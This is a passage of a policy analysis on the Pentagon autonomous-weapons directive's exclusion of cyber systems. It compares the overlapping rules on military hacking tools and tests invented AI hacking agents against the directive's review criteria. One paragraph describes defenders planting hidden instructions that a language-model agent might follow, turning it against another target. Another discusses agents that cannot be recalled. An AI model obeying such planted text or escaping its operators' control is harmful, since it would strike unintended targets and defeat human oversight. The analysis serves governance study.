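Horowitz gave the official explanation for the 2023 decision in answer to a reporter on a press call the day the new directive took effect. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, he said he believed the 2012 directive had excluded cyber systems and that the update did not change this. He said the department had not thought it necessary "at this time" to add a cyber requirement to the directive because "a number of different policies" govern the development, deployment and use of cyber systems.

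Horowitz gave a clear answer about 2023 but didn't explain the 2012 exclusion. He said only that he believed the original directive had excluded cyber. He also didn't name the other policies, and his answer doesn't establish whether they require similar testing and approval. The words "at this time" left room for a later change, but he didn't say what would prompt one.

Horowitz's reasoning resembles his 2025 argument about weapons that are exempt from senior review. He wrote that non-lethal systems and defences for bases and ships do not need the extra review because existing processes are enough to make them safe. But those weapons must still meet the directive's general requirements, while cyber weapons are governed only by other policies.

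Cyber probably also stayed out in 2023 because the people running the revision did not want to make major changes. Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023), and said that the Pentagon's ten-year deadline for reviewing directives had driven the timing. In an interview published as CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), he called the revision "mostly a good governance move", meant to clarify what the policy did and did not allow. Adding cyber would have turned that clarification into a new policy, with new definitions to negotiate.

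Including cyber would probably also have delayed the revision, which was arguably already late. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* notes that the original directive was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it. The new version came out two months later.

Scharre's argument had nevertheless weakened by 2023. In 2012, a failure to agree on cyber could have left the Pentagon with no policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon already had a policy in 2023, so officials could have dropped cyber and reissued the rest if negotiations over it had failed.

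However, the Pentagon appears to have kept the cyber exclusion deliberately. The 2023 drafters changed its wording and added a new exclusion for systems that are not weapons, so someone must have reviewed the list. Horowitz's answer also supports this, though the evidence does not show how much debate there was.

### Most critics did not mention it

Nextgov was unusual in treating the exclusion as news in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists summarised the directive without mentioning the exclusion. In its review of the 2012 text, Human Rights Watch examined waivers, testing, exports and ambiguous wording. It listed enemy cyber attacks as one possible cause of autonomous weapon failure, but did not discuss autonomous weapons that carry out cyber attacks. It also criticised the directive's scope for leaving out the CIA, without mentioning the cyber exclusion.

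Some people worried about decisions in cyberspace being made too fast, but they raised this in a separate debate about the military's cyber rules of engagement. Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, who had worked on some of the first such rules in the 1990s, told Arms Control Today in December 2012 that he was "deeply worried" about the new ones. He thought the Pentagon was likely to let fairly junior officers retaliate against cyber attacks. He considered this unnecessary because cyber conflicts develop over weeks, months or years, which leaves senior people time to deliberate. He was talking about officers, but his argument would apply at least as well to software that decides to strike back.

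The exclusion received little more attention as the revision approached. In 2022 Gregory Allen of CSIS listed four issues for the Pentagon to address, including how to handle the retraining of machine-learning models, but not the cyber exclusion. He grouped cyber weapons with missile defences as broadly accepted kinds of autonomous weapon that dozens of militaries already used. That may have been a fair description of existing malware, much of which spreads by itself following fixed instructions, but it applies less well to an AI agent that chooses its own actions.

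The reactions to the final text were similar. Human Rights Watch examined the wording closely enough to ask officials why "shall" had become "will", but said nothing about cyber. The arms control and defence experts interviewed by Breaking Defense discussed robot dogs, missile defences and proliferation. Kahn (2023) praised the revision's clarity in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* but did not discuss the exclusion. The line-by-line commentary in which Scharre set out to cover only the most significant changes has no note on it either.

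This silence is not good evidence that critics approved of the exclusion. Human Rights Watch was campaigning against "killer robots", and Kahn points out that it had even called the 2012 version a moratorium on them, which she considers a mischaracterisation. There was so much confusion about the weapons the directive covered that few people asked about those it excluded. DefenseScoop did ask, and without its question there might be no official explanation for the 2023 decision.

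## Which other rules govern military hacking tools, and do they do the same job?

Other policies do govern cyber systems, as Horowitz said in 2023, but the public ones do only part of what the directive does. Most of them govern operations by setting who may order a particular intrusion and whom the Pentagon must tell about it. Military lawyers also review many hacking tools before anyone uses them, and the Pentagon's general AI principles apply to any tool that contains AI. But no known public rule requires senior officials to approve a hacking tool before the military develops or fields it.

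Under the directive, three officials decide whether the military may have a certain kind of missile, before anyone knows where it will be used. Approval of an operation covers a particular mission with a known purpose and target. A new autonomous missile usually needs both approvals. The Department of Defense calls the directive's approvals "supplementary" to the requirements of other policies, and whoever fires the missile must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. So a strict process for approving cyber operations does not, by itself, replace a review of the tools.

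### Who approves a cyber operation?

Presidents have set the rules for approving offensive cyber operations since at least 2012, when Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20. The order is still classified, but Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013, so its terms are known.

The order's rules depended on what an operation was meant to do. The copy posted by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified and leaked documents, defines an offensive operation as one intended to "enable or produce cyber effects" outside US government networks. The order put network defence, intelligence collection and some defensive operations in separate categories. The president had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", meaning loss of life, serious retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, or serious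 harm to foreign policy or the economy.

These are sensible checks before an attack, and some overlap with the directive's concern about unintended engagements. But officials were judging the likely results of an operation. The order set no tests that a tool had to pass, although its definition of an offensive operation included "related programs or activities", which might have covered some work on tools.

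Donald Trump replaced Obama's order in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is not public, so outsiders know about it mostly from officials' remarks and press reports. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) brings these together. Obama's order had required several departments, including State and Defense, to agree on an operation. NSPM-13 allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations. Whoever holds that authority can then make decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise have made. A member of the Joint Staff said in 2018 that some decisions would always stay with the president, but the public does not know which.

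The process also covers defensive operations, and departments other than the Pentagon can use it, according to a letter reproduced in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*. The co-chairs led a commission that Congress had set up to study cyber strategy. They opposed changes that the Biden administration was preparing in 2022 because they feared losing the speed that delegation had brought.

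Those changes also concerned who had a say in an operation. The Pentagon had been able to override a State Department objection without explaining itself and without the White House knowing. Under the new policy, Lin reported, the Pentagon would have to keep both the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead. The main worry was operations that pass through the networks of countries that are not the target.

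NSPM-13 apparently still applies. In August 2026, the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* described it as the source of the review and approval process for the Pentagon's offensive cyber operations. It is less clear whether the 2022 changes remain in effect.

The new memorandum that Wiley analysed has a similar design. It allows vetted private companies to carry out offensive cyber operations against foreign cybercriminals, and officials must approve every package of operations in writing, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security each designate one of the two directors who oversee the programme (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Pentagon does not run the programme, so the memorandum does little to show how military tools are governed.

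For a single mission, the presidential rules can be stricter than anything in the directive. A commander can often fire an approved missile without asking Washington, while a cyber operation that might kill people could need the president's approval. But officials can only approve an operation sensibly if they can predict what the tool will do. That is fairly easy for a program that follows fixed instructions on a known machine. An AI hacking agent chooses its own route, so predicting what it will do depends on how well someone has tested it beforehand. Nothing public about NSPM-13 suggests that it requires such tests.

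Delegation adds to this problem. If the Secretary of Defense has standing authority for a type of operation, the military may use the same agent many times, and each approval may rely on assumptions about the agent that nobody has rechecked.

### What does Congress learn?

Three sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, deal with military cyber operations and cyber weapons. They authorize the Pentagon to conduct cyber operations and require it to report to Congress, but none sets standards for building a tool.

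Section 394, the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare for cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized", but does not specify who must authorise most of them. It treats clandestine operations as traditional military activities, not covert action, so they do not need the presidential finding that covert action requires. The Secretary must brief the defence committees every quarter on the previous quarter's operations.

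Section 395, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, requires faster notice of riskier operations. The Secretary must notify the committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive operation, offensive or defensive. For example, an operation can qualify as sensitive if officials see a medium or high chance of political retaliation or unwanted detection, or if it is expected to have, or does have, medium or high collateral effects. The Secretary may add other cases.

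Section 396 is the closest of the three to the directive, because it concerns the weapons themselves. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to send the committees two kinds of notice:

- every quarter, the combined results of legal reviews of any cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon";
- within 48 hours, notice that the military has used such a capability as a weapon, if a military department had approved it for that use under international law.

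Neither notice is required for covert action or for training exercises that the affected countries have consented to. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mentions no amendment to any of the three sections, but it covers only selected parts of that law.

Section 396 narrows the reporting gap left by the cyber exclusion. The Pentagon would not have to include an AI hacking agent in its yearly report on autonomous weapons, but if it intended to use the agent as a weapon, the committees should still receive the results of the legal review and prompt notice of its use. They would not necessarily learn that the agent was autonomous, because the statute applies equally to a program that a person controls at every step. These sections also give them no power to approve or reject a tool, and the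 48-hour notices arrive after the military has acted.

### Legal review of the tool

Legal review is the clearest example of a rule that does for cyber tools what the directive does for missiles. Lawyers are supposed to review the tool itself before the military acquires or uses it.

The legal review requirement comes from general Pentagon policy. DoD Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, requires an authorised lawyer to review the intended purchase of a weapon for consistency with domestic and international law. DoD Directive 2311.01, on the law of war, also provides for legal reviews of weapons. Neither directive excludes cyber weapons or makes review depend on how autonomous a weapon is. Section 396 refers to reviews of cyber weapons "pursuant to" Directive 5000.01, which confirms that the directive applies to them.

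The Law of War Manual's chapter on cyber operations says that not every cyber capability is a weapon, and it leaves the services to specify in their own regulations which capabilities need legal review. The Air Force's 2011 regulation covered modified tools as well as new ones, but it exempted tools meant only for collecting data. An AI agent approved for spying might therefore have no legal review on file when someone first wants to use it for sabotage.

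The legal review is fairly narrow. Under the Air Force regulation, the main issues were whether a specific rule of law prohibited the weapon, whether its design would cause needless suffering, and whether it could be aimed at a military target. The last issue matters for software that spreads. The Law of War Manual says, for example, that a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems would be unlawful because it is inherently indiscriminate.

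A lawyer could reject an AI hacking agent on the same ground if nobody could keep it on its intended targets. The lawyer would need evidence of the agent's behaviour to judge that, so a good legal review might lead to more testing. But it does not replace testing, because an agent that can be used lawfully may still fail often or give its operators little idea of what it is doing. The directive sets technical requirements and also requires legal review, which suggests that the Pentagon does not consider one a substitute for the other.

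Lawyers also advise on individual operations, but Bobenrieth and Watts call US military legal resources for wartime cyber operations "sparse", especially for operations that do not amount to an "attack" under the law of war. They add that such operations make up a significant part of wartime military activity in cyberspace. Much of the official guidance is nearly a decade old.

They expect this to matter more as the military spreads its headquarters out and gives smaller units authority over cyber operations. Generalists would then do more of the legal work now done by cyber specialists at large headquarters. They cite a 2017 exercise in which a lawyer less than a year out of law school spent three weeks as the only legal adviser to a large headquarters, covering cyber along with everything else. This was an exercise, and her senior colleagues were busy elsewhere, so it isn't evidence of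 normal practice, but it is a reason not to rely too much on a lawyer noticing a tool doing something it shouldn't in the middle of an operation.

### Rules of engagement, doctrine and testing

Rules of engagement can restrict a hacking tool to certain targets or effects, or require a commander to ask permission before going further. The cyber rules that Panetta was revising in 2012 are classified, so outsiders cannot compare their limits with the directive's limits on time and area. Rules of engagement also apply during an operation, which is too late to change how a tool was designed.

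Joint doctrine is partly public but has a similar focus. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 publication on cyberspace operations calls for a properly coordinated military order before an offensive mission, with careful attention to the mission's scope and the rules of engagement. It is a guide to planning and commanding operations and does not list tests that an autonomous tool must pass.

The rules on testing are harder to assess. DoD Instruction 5000.89, the Pentagon's 2020 general testing policy, covers several purchasing routes, including one for software. A large hacking platform bought as a formal programme should therefore go through some testing, but a small tool that a military unit writes for itself may not follow any of these routes. Directive 3000.09 is stricter because it requires testing "regardless of acquisition pathway". No known public rule requires every autonomous hacking tool to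 be tested against an adaptive adversary, as the directive requires of missiles.

Cyber Command very likely does at least some testing, because a tool that crashes the target computer can ruin an operation, and one that spreads too far can expose it. But the public record contains no mention of a minimum standard, or of anyone with the power to refuse a tool that does not meet it.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes general testing rules a less reliable fallback. The Department of War (2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, that power could extend to testing policies, the directive itself and perhaps legal reviews, which the Pentagon conducts under its own directives. The strategy does not single out any of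 these for waiver, and nothing public shows that the board has waived them for a hacking tool.

According to the same document, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of its projects, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The strategy does not specify whether those weapons include hacking tools. If they do, lawyers and testers would have very little time to examine each one.

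### The White House rule for AI malware

For about 20 months, one rule came much closer to doing the directive's job. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI across the national security agencies, including the Pentagon. It left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, but its list of presumed high-impact uses included some kinds of malware.

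The malware had to be designed so that AI could act automatically and without human oversight in one of these ways:

- writing or rewriting code so as to risk unintended behaviour;
- spreading autonomously;
- physically damaging or disrupting critical infrastructure.

Many AI hacking agents would fit the list. An obvious candidate is an agent that writes its own attack code, without human oversight, as it moves through a network. An agent outside the list could still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, which included AI whose output was a principal basis for an action that could create significant risks to national security or safety. Agencies had to check each planned use against that definition.

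Before using such a tool, an agency had to assess its purpose, benefits and possible failures. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. It also had to test the tool in a realistic setting, train the operators, provide appropriate human oversight and keep monitoring the tool in use. Where practicable, reviewers who had not helped develop the tool had to evaluate it. The agency also needed a process for senior leaders to approve uses that posed significant risks.

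This was a system-level rule for AI malware that matched much of the directive, but it was weaker in some respects. It did not name particular officials who had to approve a tool, or require separate approval before development. It also did not specifically require tests against an adaptive adversary or limits on time and area, and agencies could obtain waivers. Still, it shows that the government could write safeguards for autonomous hacking tools without first settling what counts as a cyber weapon, which was one of the difficulties Scharre saw in 2012.

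The framework came out in October 2024 and gave agencies 180 days to start following these practices. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework was guidance issued under that memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too, after the safeguards for AI malware had been in operation for little more than a year. These safeguards cannot have been among the policies Horowitz had in mind, because he spoke almost two years before they existed.

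The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, or by early September 2026. It did not require the new policy to single out malware, but it told the officials writing the policy to stay as consistent as they could with the rules for AI in other government systems. If the replacement kept the old malware category, it would restore much of what the cyber exclusion removes. Without that category, AI hacking agents would be covered by more general language.

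### Which general AI rules still stand?

The Pentagon adopted its AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. They apply to AI across the department, so the cyber exclusion does not free hacking tools from them. The directive quotes all five of them, and four are relevant here:

- "Responsible" means that people exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI.
- "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
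- "Reliable" means that the AI has well-defined uses and undergoes testing for them throughout its life.
- "Governable" means that people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The remaining principle, "equitable", concerns unintended bias.

On paper, these principles set several of the same requirements for an AI hacking agent that the directive sets for a missile. An agent that nobody could stop would seem to breach the last of the four. But the principles are too general to specify how much testing is enough or which official must approve a tool. For weapons, the directive turns them into specific duties and assigns those to particular offices, but there is no public equivalent for cyber tools.

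The principles survived the January 2026 strategy, though in a weaker position. The strategy never mentions them, and its section on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" is mostly about ideological "tuning" of models and restrictions that companies place on the military's use of them. It also orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

The strategy's list of blockers includes testing, certification and "other policies". Its remarks on responsible AI are in a different section and do not cancel the principles. Defense One (2026) therefore went a little too far in reporting that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethical considerations as blockers to be eliminated. But the report is right about the strategy's general direction, and an official who wanted to give the principles less weight could cite the strategy.

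Congress has given the Pentagon's ethical AI principles some protection. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the principles. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this requirement because it is set by statute. However, the statute does not fix the wording of the principles, so the Pentagon could presumably revise them.

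The framework could become an important system-level rule for AI hacking agents, depending on whether it applies to them in practice and what happens to a model that fails. Section 1512 of the same act requires a security policy for all AI used in the department, covering dangers such as data poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). That policy would partly match the directive's requirement to guard weapons against tampering.

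The June 2026 memorandum does not cancel the principles either, and it requires that all AI the national security agencies adopt be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. An agent that stopped communicating inside a foreign network and could not be recalled would be hard to reconcile with that definition.

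The memorandum also told the director of the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, at an appropriate classification level. Those methods might eventually provide the testing standard that hacking agents lack, though they might be secret. The memorandum's order to update Directive 3000.09 could also change the requirements that these other rules are being compared with.

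The United States also launched an international commitment in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is not legally binding, but it covers military AI in general, with no exception for cyber. States that endorse it agree that they should test their military AI, conduct legal reviews and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. They also agree that senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", not only weapons. A damaging AI hacking agent could well be one of these applications.

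Sasha Baker, then acting head of the Pentagon's policy office, described the declaration as a way to advance international norms and exchange good practice, in a Pentagon announcement published by the 315th Airlift Wing. The 2024 White House framework went further within the US government, ordering that military AI "shall adhere" to the declaration's principles and measures. The June 2026 memorandum removed the framework and that order with it. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum mentions the declaration or withdraws from it, so it still stands, but only as a political commitment.

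### How the rules compare

The table compares each of the directive's main duties with the closest public rule for an AI hacking agent as of the June 2026 memorandum. It leaves out the 2024 framework. "None public" means no matching public rule is known, though a classified one may exist.

| Duty under the directive | Closest public rule for an AI hacking agent | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
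| Human judgment over the use of force | AI Ethical Principles ("responsible") | Partial. It concerns the use of AI in general |
| Limits of time and area | None public | Orders for an operation may set limits |
| Testing against an adaptive adversary | AI Ethical Principles ("reliable") and general testing policy | Partial. Neither clearly requires this kind of test for every tool |
| Ability to shut the system down | AI Ethical Principles ("governable") and the June 2026 memorandum ("controllable") | Good in substance, but with little detail |
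| Legal review | DoD Directive 5000.01 and service regulations | Good, if the tool counts as a weapon or a service regulation covers it |
| Senior approval before development | None public | Ordinary purchasing decisions may apply to large programmes |
| Senior approval before fielding | None public | The president, or officials with delegated authority, approve operations |
| New review after major changes | Air Force legal review of modified tools (2011) | Partial. It covers only the law |

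The directive is commonly said to require approval of systems, while cyber rules require approval of operations. This is true of approval by senior officials. For a hacking agent, the public rules involve senior officials only when someone proposes an operation.

Some of the cyber rules do apply to the tools themselves. Legal review checks the tool, and a lawyer can reject it on legal grounds. The AI principles apply from the design stage onwards. But no public rule requires someone with authority to examine the evidence about a tool's behaviour and decide whether it is reliable and controllable enough for the military to have.

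The other rules are also a weaker substitute for the directive when a hacking tool acts autonomously without using AI. A self-spreading worm that follows fixed instructions needs a legal review if it is a weapon, but the AI principles and the June 2026 memorandum do not cover it. The directive makes no such distinction for physical weapons, because its definition of autonomy does not depend on AI.

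### What the classified rules might contain

Secrecy greatly limits this comparison. NSPM-13, probably the most important document, remains classified. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* reported that even Congress had to wait more than a year to see it. The cyber rules of engagement are also secret. The January 2026 strategy has a classified annex, and the June memorandum ordered one of its own. Cyber Command may also have internal rules about its tools, since Sanger and Pascucci drafted an instruction for it on cyber weapons.

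An outsider therefore cannot conclude that the Pentagon fields AI hacking agents without testing them, or that no senior official ever reviews one. A classified rule could require both testing and senior review. Some system-level checks are reasonable to expect, because a failed tool could do serious damage to an operation and to relations with other countries.

After reading NSPM-13, which is secret, one member of Congress said they were "more confident that the necessary checks are in place" for American actions in cyberspace to contribute to stability. This carries some weight, because the member had been in a position to criticise the document. But the statement concerns the approval of operations, not autonomy, and it dates from before AI agents could carry out an intrusion by themselves.

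Outsiders also cannot confirm that the secret rules are as demanding as the directive, although the Pentagon could describe in general terms what the rules require without revealing any particular tool.

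## What would the directive ask of an AI hacking agent if the exclusion were removed?

If the Pentagon deleted paragraph 1.1.b(1), the cyber exclusion, and changed nothing else, the directive would cover AI hacking agents that count as weapons. They would have to meet its general requirements for human judgment, testing and training. But many would probably still not need senior review, because paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

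The Department of Defense included a flow chart in the 2023 directive to help programmes work out whether a weapon needs senior review. Three invented agents show where the chart would lead:

- The file-copying agent gets into a foreign ministry's network and copies documents without changing anything.
- The logistics agent has orders to disrupt an enemy army's supply system for two days. It finds the servers that run the system, decides which ones to disable and shuts them down.
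- The grid agent has orders to cut the power to an enemy naval base for six hours. It gets into the grid operator's control network, decides which circuit breakers to open and opens them.

None of them is based on a known American system. All three work without further instructions once an operator has started them.

| Invented agent | Is it a weapon system? | Does it select and engage targets? | Has an operator already selected a specific target group? | Does paragraph 1.2.d(4) excuse it? | Likely result |
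|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-copying agent | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Outside the directive |
| Logistics agent | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | General duties, but no senior review |
| Grid agent | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | General duties, and probably senior review |

### Is it a weapon, and who picks the target?

The flow chart is for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a programme first has to establish whether its proposed system is one. The directive would not cover the file-copying agent, because paragraph 1.1.b(7), which excludes systems that are not weapons, would still be in force.

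The other two agents are probably weapon systems. *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* (2009), written by U.S. Strategic Command when it oversaw military network warfare, adapts the Pentagon's standard definition of a weapon system to cyber. It defines a cyber weapon system as one or more weaponised offensive capabilities, plus the equipment, people and means of delivery they need. The lexicon also classes every form of offensive cyber warfare as fires, and by its reasoning fires come from weapons. Many of its definitions were only proposals, and it is much older than AI agents, but it is useful because it applies the military's terms directly to software.

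The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The logistics agent does this when it decides which servers to shut down, and the grid agent when it picks breakers. Some other cases are harder because the directive doesn't define "engage". An intruder often breaks into several computers on the way to the one it wants. If an agent only passes through a machine, it has probably not used force against it. But USSTRATCOM describes flooding a communications link with traffic to cut off a server behind it, and counts this as an attack on the link. So if an operator names a single server and leaves the method to the agent, the agent might attack something else that nobody had selected.

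People would argue about such cases because, as Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The operator's order determines whether the logistics agent is autonomous or semi-autonomous. If the order lists twelve servers, the operator has selected the targets and the agent is semi-autonomous. If the order covers any server that runs the army's supply software, the operator has described a general class of targets, like a model of tank, and the agent is autonomous.

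An order to disable "the network at this depot" falls in between. An officer can select a tank formation without counting the tanks, so perhaps an officer can also select a network without listing its machines. But a network's boundaries are harder to identify, and it may include a contractor's computers or rented cloud servers that nobody on the American side knew about.

Under the directive, a homing missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when its seeker turns on. By analogy, an agent could count as semi-autonomous if its software confined it to a set of addresses where the operator expected to find only the chosen machines. The invented logistics agent has no such limit.

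The grid agent's operator selected the naval base, but no operator selected the breakers that the agent acts on directly. Those breakers belong to the grid and may supply other customers too, so it would be a weak argument to say that the base is the target and the breakers are only the means of attacking it.

### Does the exemption for non-lethal force apply?

Both agents have now reached the flow chart's exemptions. Two cover supervised defensive weapons, so they don't apply to an agent that attacks. The remaining one, paragraph 1.2.d(4), covers autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to "materiel targets" and do so "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E, the Pentagon's directive on non-lethal weapons.

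Directive 3000.09 does not define "non-lethal" or "non-kinetic". According to USSTRATCOM, a non-lethal weapon is one that is not intended to kill or permanently injure people, even if it sometimes might. USSTRATCOM gives software for attacking computer networks as an example of a weapon that is both non-lethal and non-kinetic. On that basis, the logistics agent clearly counts as both.

The grid agent is harder to classify. USSTRATCOM notes that the direct effects of a network attack are virtual but that kinetic effects can follow immediately. When the agent sends a command, a physical switch moves and the current stops. The exemption concerns the force a weapon applies, which suggests looking at the command rather than its results. But it would be strange to call an agent non-kinetic if its purpose was to wreck generators by closing breakers at the wrong moment. The lexicon is also an unreliable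 guide to what the drafters meant, because it classes some radio jamming as kinetic, while the 2012 directive gave electronic attack as an example of non-kinetic force.

The exemption also requires the target to be "materiel". The 2023 directive uses the definition in the *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), which covers all items needed to equip, operate, maintain and support military activities. An army's supply servers fit that definition, but the data on them may not, since USSTRATCOM considered it "quite a linguistic stretch" to call information materiel. An agent that shut down the servers could therefore be exempt, while one that altered the delivery orders stored on them might not be. A civilian power grid may not count as materiel either, because only part of what it does supports the military.

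Scharre reads the term more simply, as the military's word for equipment as opposed to people. Servers and breakers both qualify on that reading. Officials probably have this meaning in mind when they use the exemption, though a lawyer who followed the glossary would have grounds to disagree.

The reference to the other directive causes the most trouble. The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) covers weapons explicitly designed and primarily used to incapacitate people or materiel immediately, while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. It does not apply to "cyber operations" or "any other military capability not explicitly designed" for that purpose. A lawyer might argue from the second phrase that cyber tools designed for that purpose are covered, but the plainer reading is that all cyber operations are excluded.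 *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same reading. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, which lists the Pentagon's current directives, still showed both unchanged in August 2026.

Paragraph 1.2.d(4) can therefore be read in two ways. On the strict reading, it exempts only weapons that Directive 3000.03E governs. No hacking agent could qualify, so the logistics and grid agents would both need senior review. On the looser reading, a weapon must comply with Directive 3000.03E only where that directive applies. A hacking agent could then be exempt, since it would have no requirements there to violate.

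The looser reading seems somewhat more likely, for two reasons. First, Directive 3000.03E also excludes radio jamming, so the strict reading would require senior review for autonomous jammers. That would be a large change from the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which gave electronic attack as its example of exempt force. The 2023 version dropped the example, so the drafters may have intended the change, but Scharre set out to cover the most significant revisions and did not mention this one. Second, the flow chart omits Directive 3000.03E. Its last question is whether the weapon "only" applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The chart is an aid and the text takes priority, but the omission suggests that the drafters did not see the reference as a separate requirement.

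If the looser reading is right, deleting the cyber exclusion would have a limited effect on the logistics agent and the many other agents that disable computers without damaging machinery. Their developers would have to test them, limit their engagements and obtain legal reviews, but the three senior officials would not have to approve them. The Pentagon would have a written record of why each agent was exempt from that approval. A commander who later wanted to use the logistics agent against machinery that could kill people would need senior approval first.

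The standards in Directive 3000.03E could still help separate the mild cases from the serious ones. The Department of Defense expects non-lethal weapons to have predictable and relatively reversible effects, and it usually measures reversibility by the time and effort the target needs to recover. Servers that restart after two days would meet that standard, but servers with wiped disks and no backups might not. The breakers opened by the grid agent can be closed again quickly, although the blackout might kill hospital patients before then.

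The grid agent's claim to the exemption is weak on several points, so its developers should expect a senior review. To be certain that such agents received one, the Pentagon would have to amend paragraph 1.2.d(4) as well as delete the exclusion.

### Could the grid agent pass a senior review?

The officials would examine the grid agent twice. Before formal development, they would check its design, test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they would look for test results, trained operators and a completed legal review.

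Some of the criteria would carry over with little change. Lawyers already review many cyber tools, and instructors can teach people to use an agent much as they would any other complicated weapon. A 2009 USSTRATCOM lexicon lists what a network-attack weapon should have before it is used, including a means of operator control, testing, safeguards, people trained on that particular weapon and a recorder to log its use. The lexicon describes these as best practices, and whether they are still in use isn't public, but the directive's criteria would not be entirely new to military hackers.

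The time limit would also work for the agent, because a clock inside it can enforce the limit even if the agent loses contact. But if the agent only shuts itself down after six hours, the breakers stay open until somebody closes them. The designers would have to decide whether ending the engagement means the agent stops acting, restores the power or hands control back to an operator. They would also have to make sure any copies it had left on other machines stopped.

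Other criteria need to be adapted for software. "Geographic area" is one example, because data may cross several countries to reach a nearby target. USSTRATCOM points out that the exact path of an attack over the internet often can't be known in advance. Limits based on named networks, organisations or types of equipment would work better than geographic ones. The Pentagon could use such limits without rewriting the directive, since the criterion already includes "other applicable environmental and operational parameters".

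Even a list of permitted substations would not limit the grid agent enough, because opening one breaker pushes electricity onto other lines, which may then overload and trip. The agent could black out a neighbouring region without leaving its list, so its limits would have to cover electrical effects as well as the equipment it may operate.

The officials must also verify that the design and the intended use take account of risks to non-targets. Scharre calls this an important addition to the 2023 directive, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. The people a missile puts at risk are usually near the target, but a hacking agent may endanger people far away who depend on the same computer. An army might rent space on a commercial server that also holds a hospital's records, or one control room might manage the power for both the naval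 base and the hospital. USSTRATCOM warns that some physical results of a cyber operation may be "unknowable by the operator". A designer could require the agent to check what else depends on a machine before acting on it, but checking takes time and requires more intrusion, and the agent may still miss something.

Protection against tampering also needs a broader meaning. The enemy can capture a hacking tool and reuse it, which was already a concern in the 2009 lexicon. An AI agent is also vulnerable through the files it reads, because language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in text. The grid's defenders could plant such instructions in their own network and perhaps turn the agent against a different target.

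### The criteria that are hard to meet

Realistic testing would be the hardest requirement to meet. USSTRATCOM compares cyber weapons with the Mk 84, a common unguided bomb that explodes with the same force in a desert or a city. A cyber weapon depends on many details of its target, such as the operating system. If these differ from what the developers expected, the weapon will probably fail, and the enemy may detect it. A successful test on one network is therefore weak evidence that the weapon will work on another. The Pentagon could build a replica of the grid's control system, but the replica would be only as accurate as the available intelligence.

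An AI agent can adjust when the real network turns out to be different, so it is less likely to fail for that reason alone. But each adjustment may be behaviour the testers have never seen. USSTRATCOM wanted developers to build in a limited set of adjustments and test them beforehand, and assumed that a weapon with unlimited flexibility would be too expensive and impractical. An agent that writes its own commands is much closer to unlimited flexibility than any tool of 2009 was.

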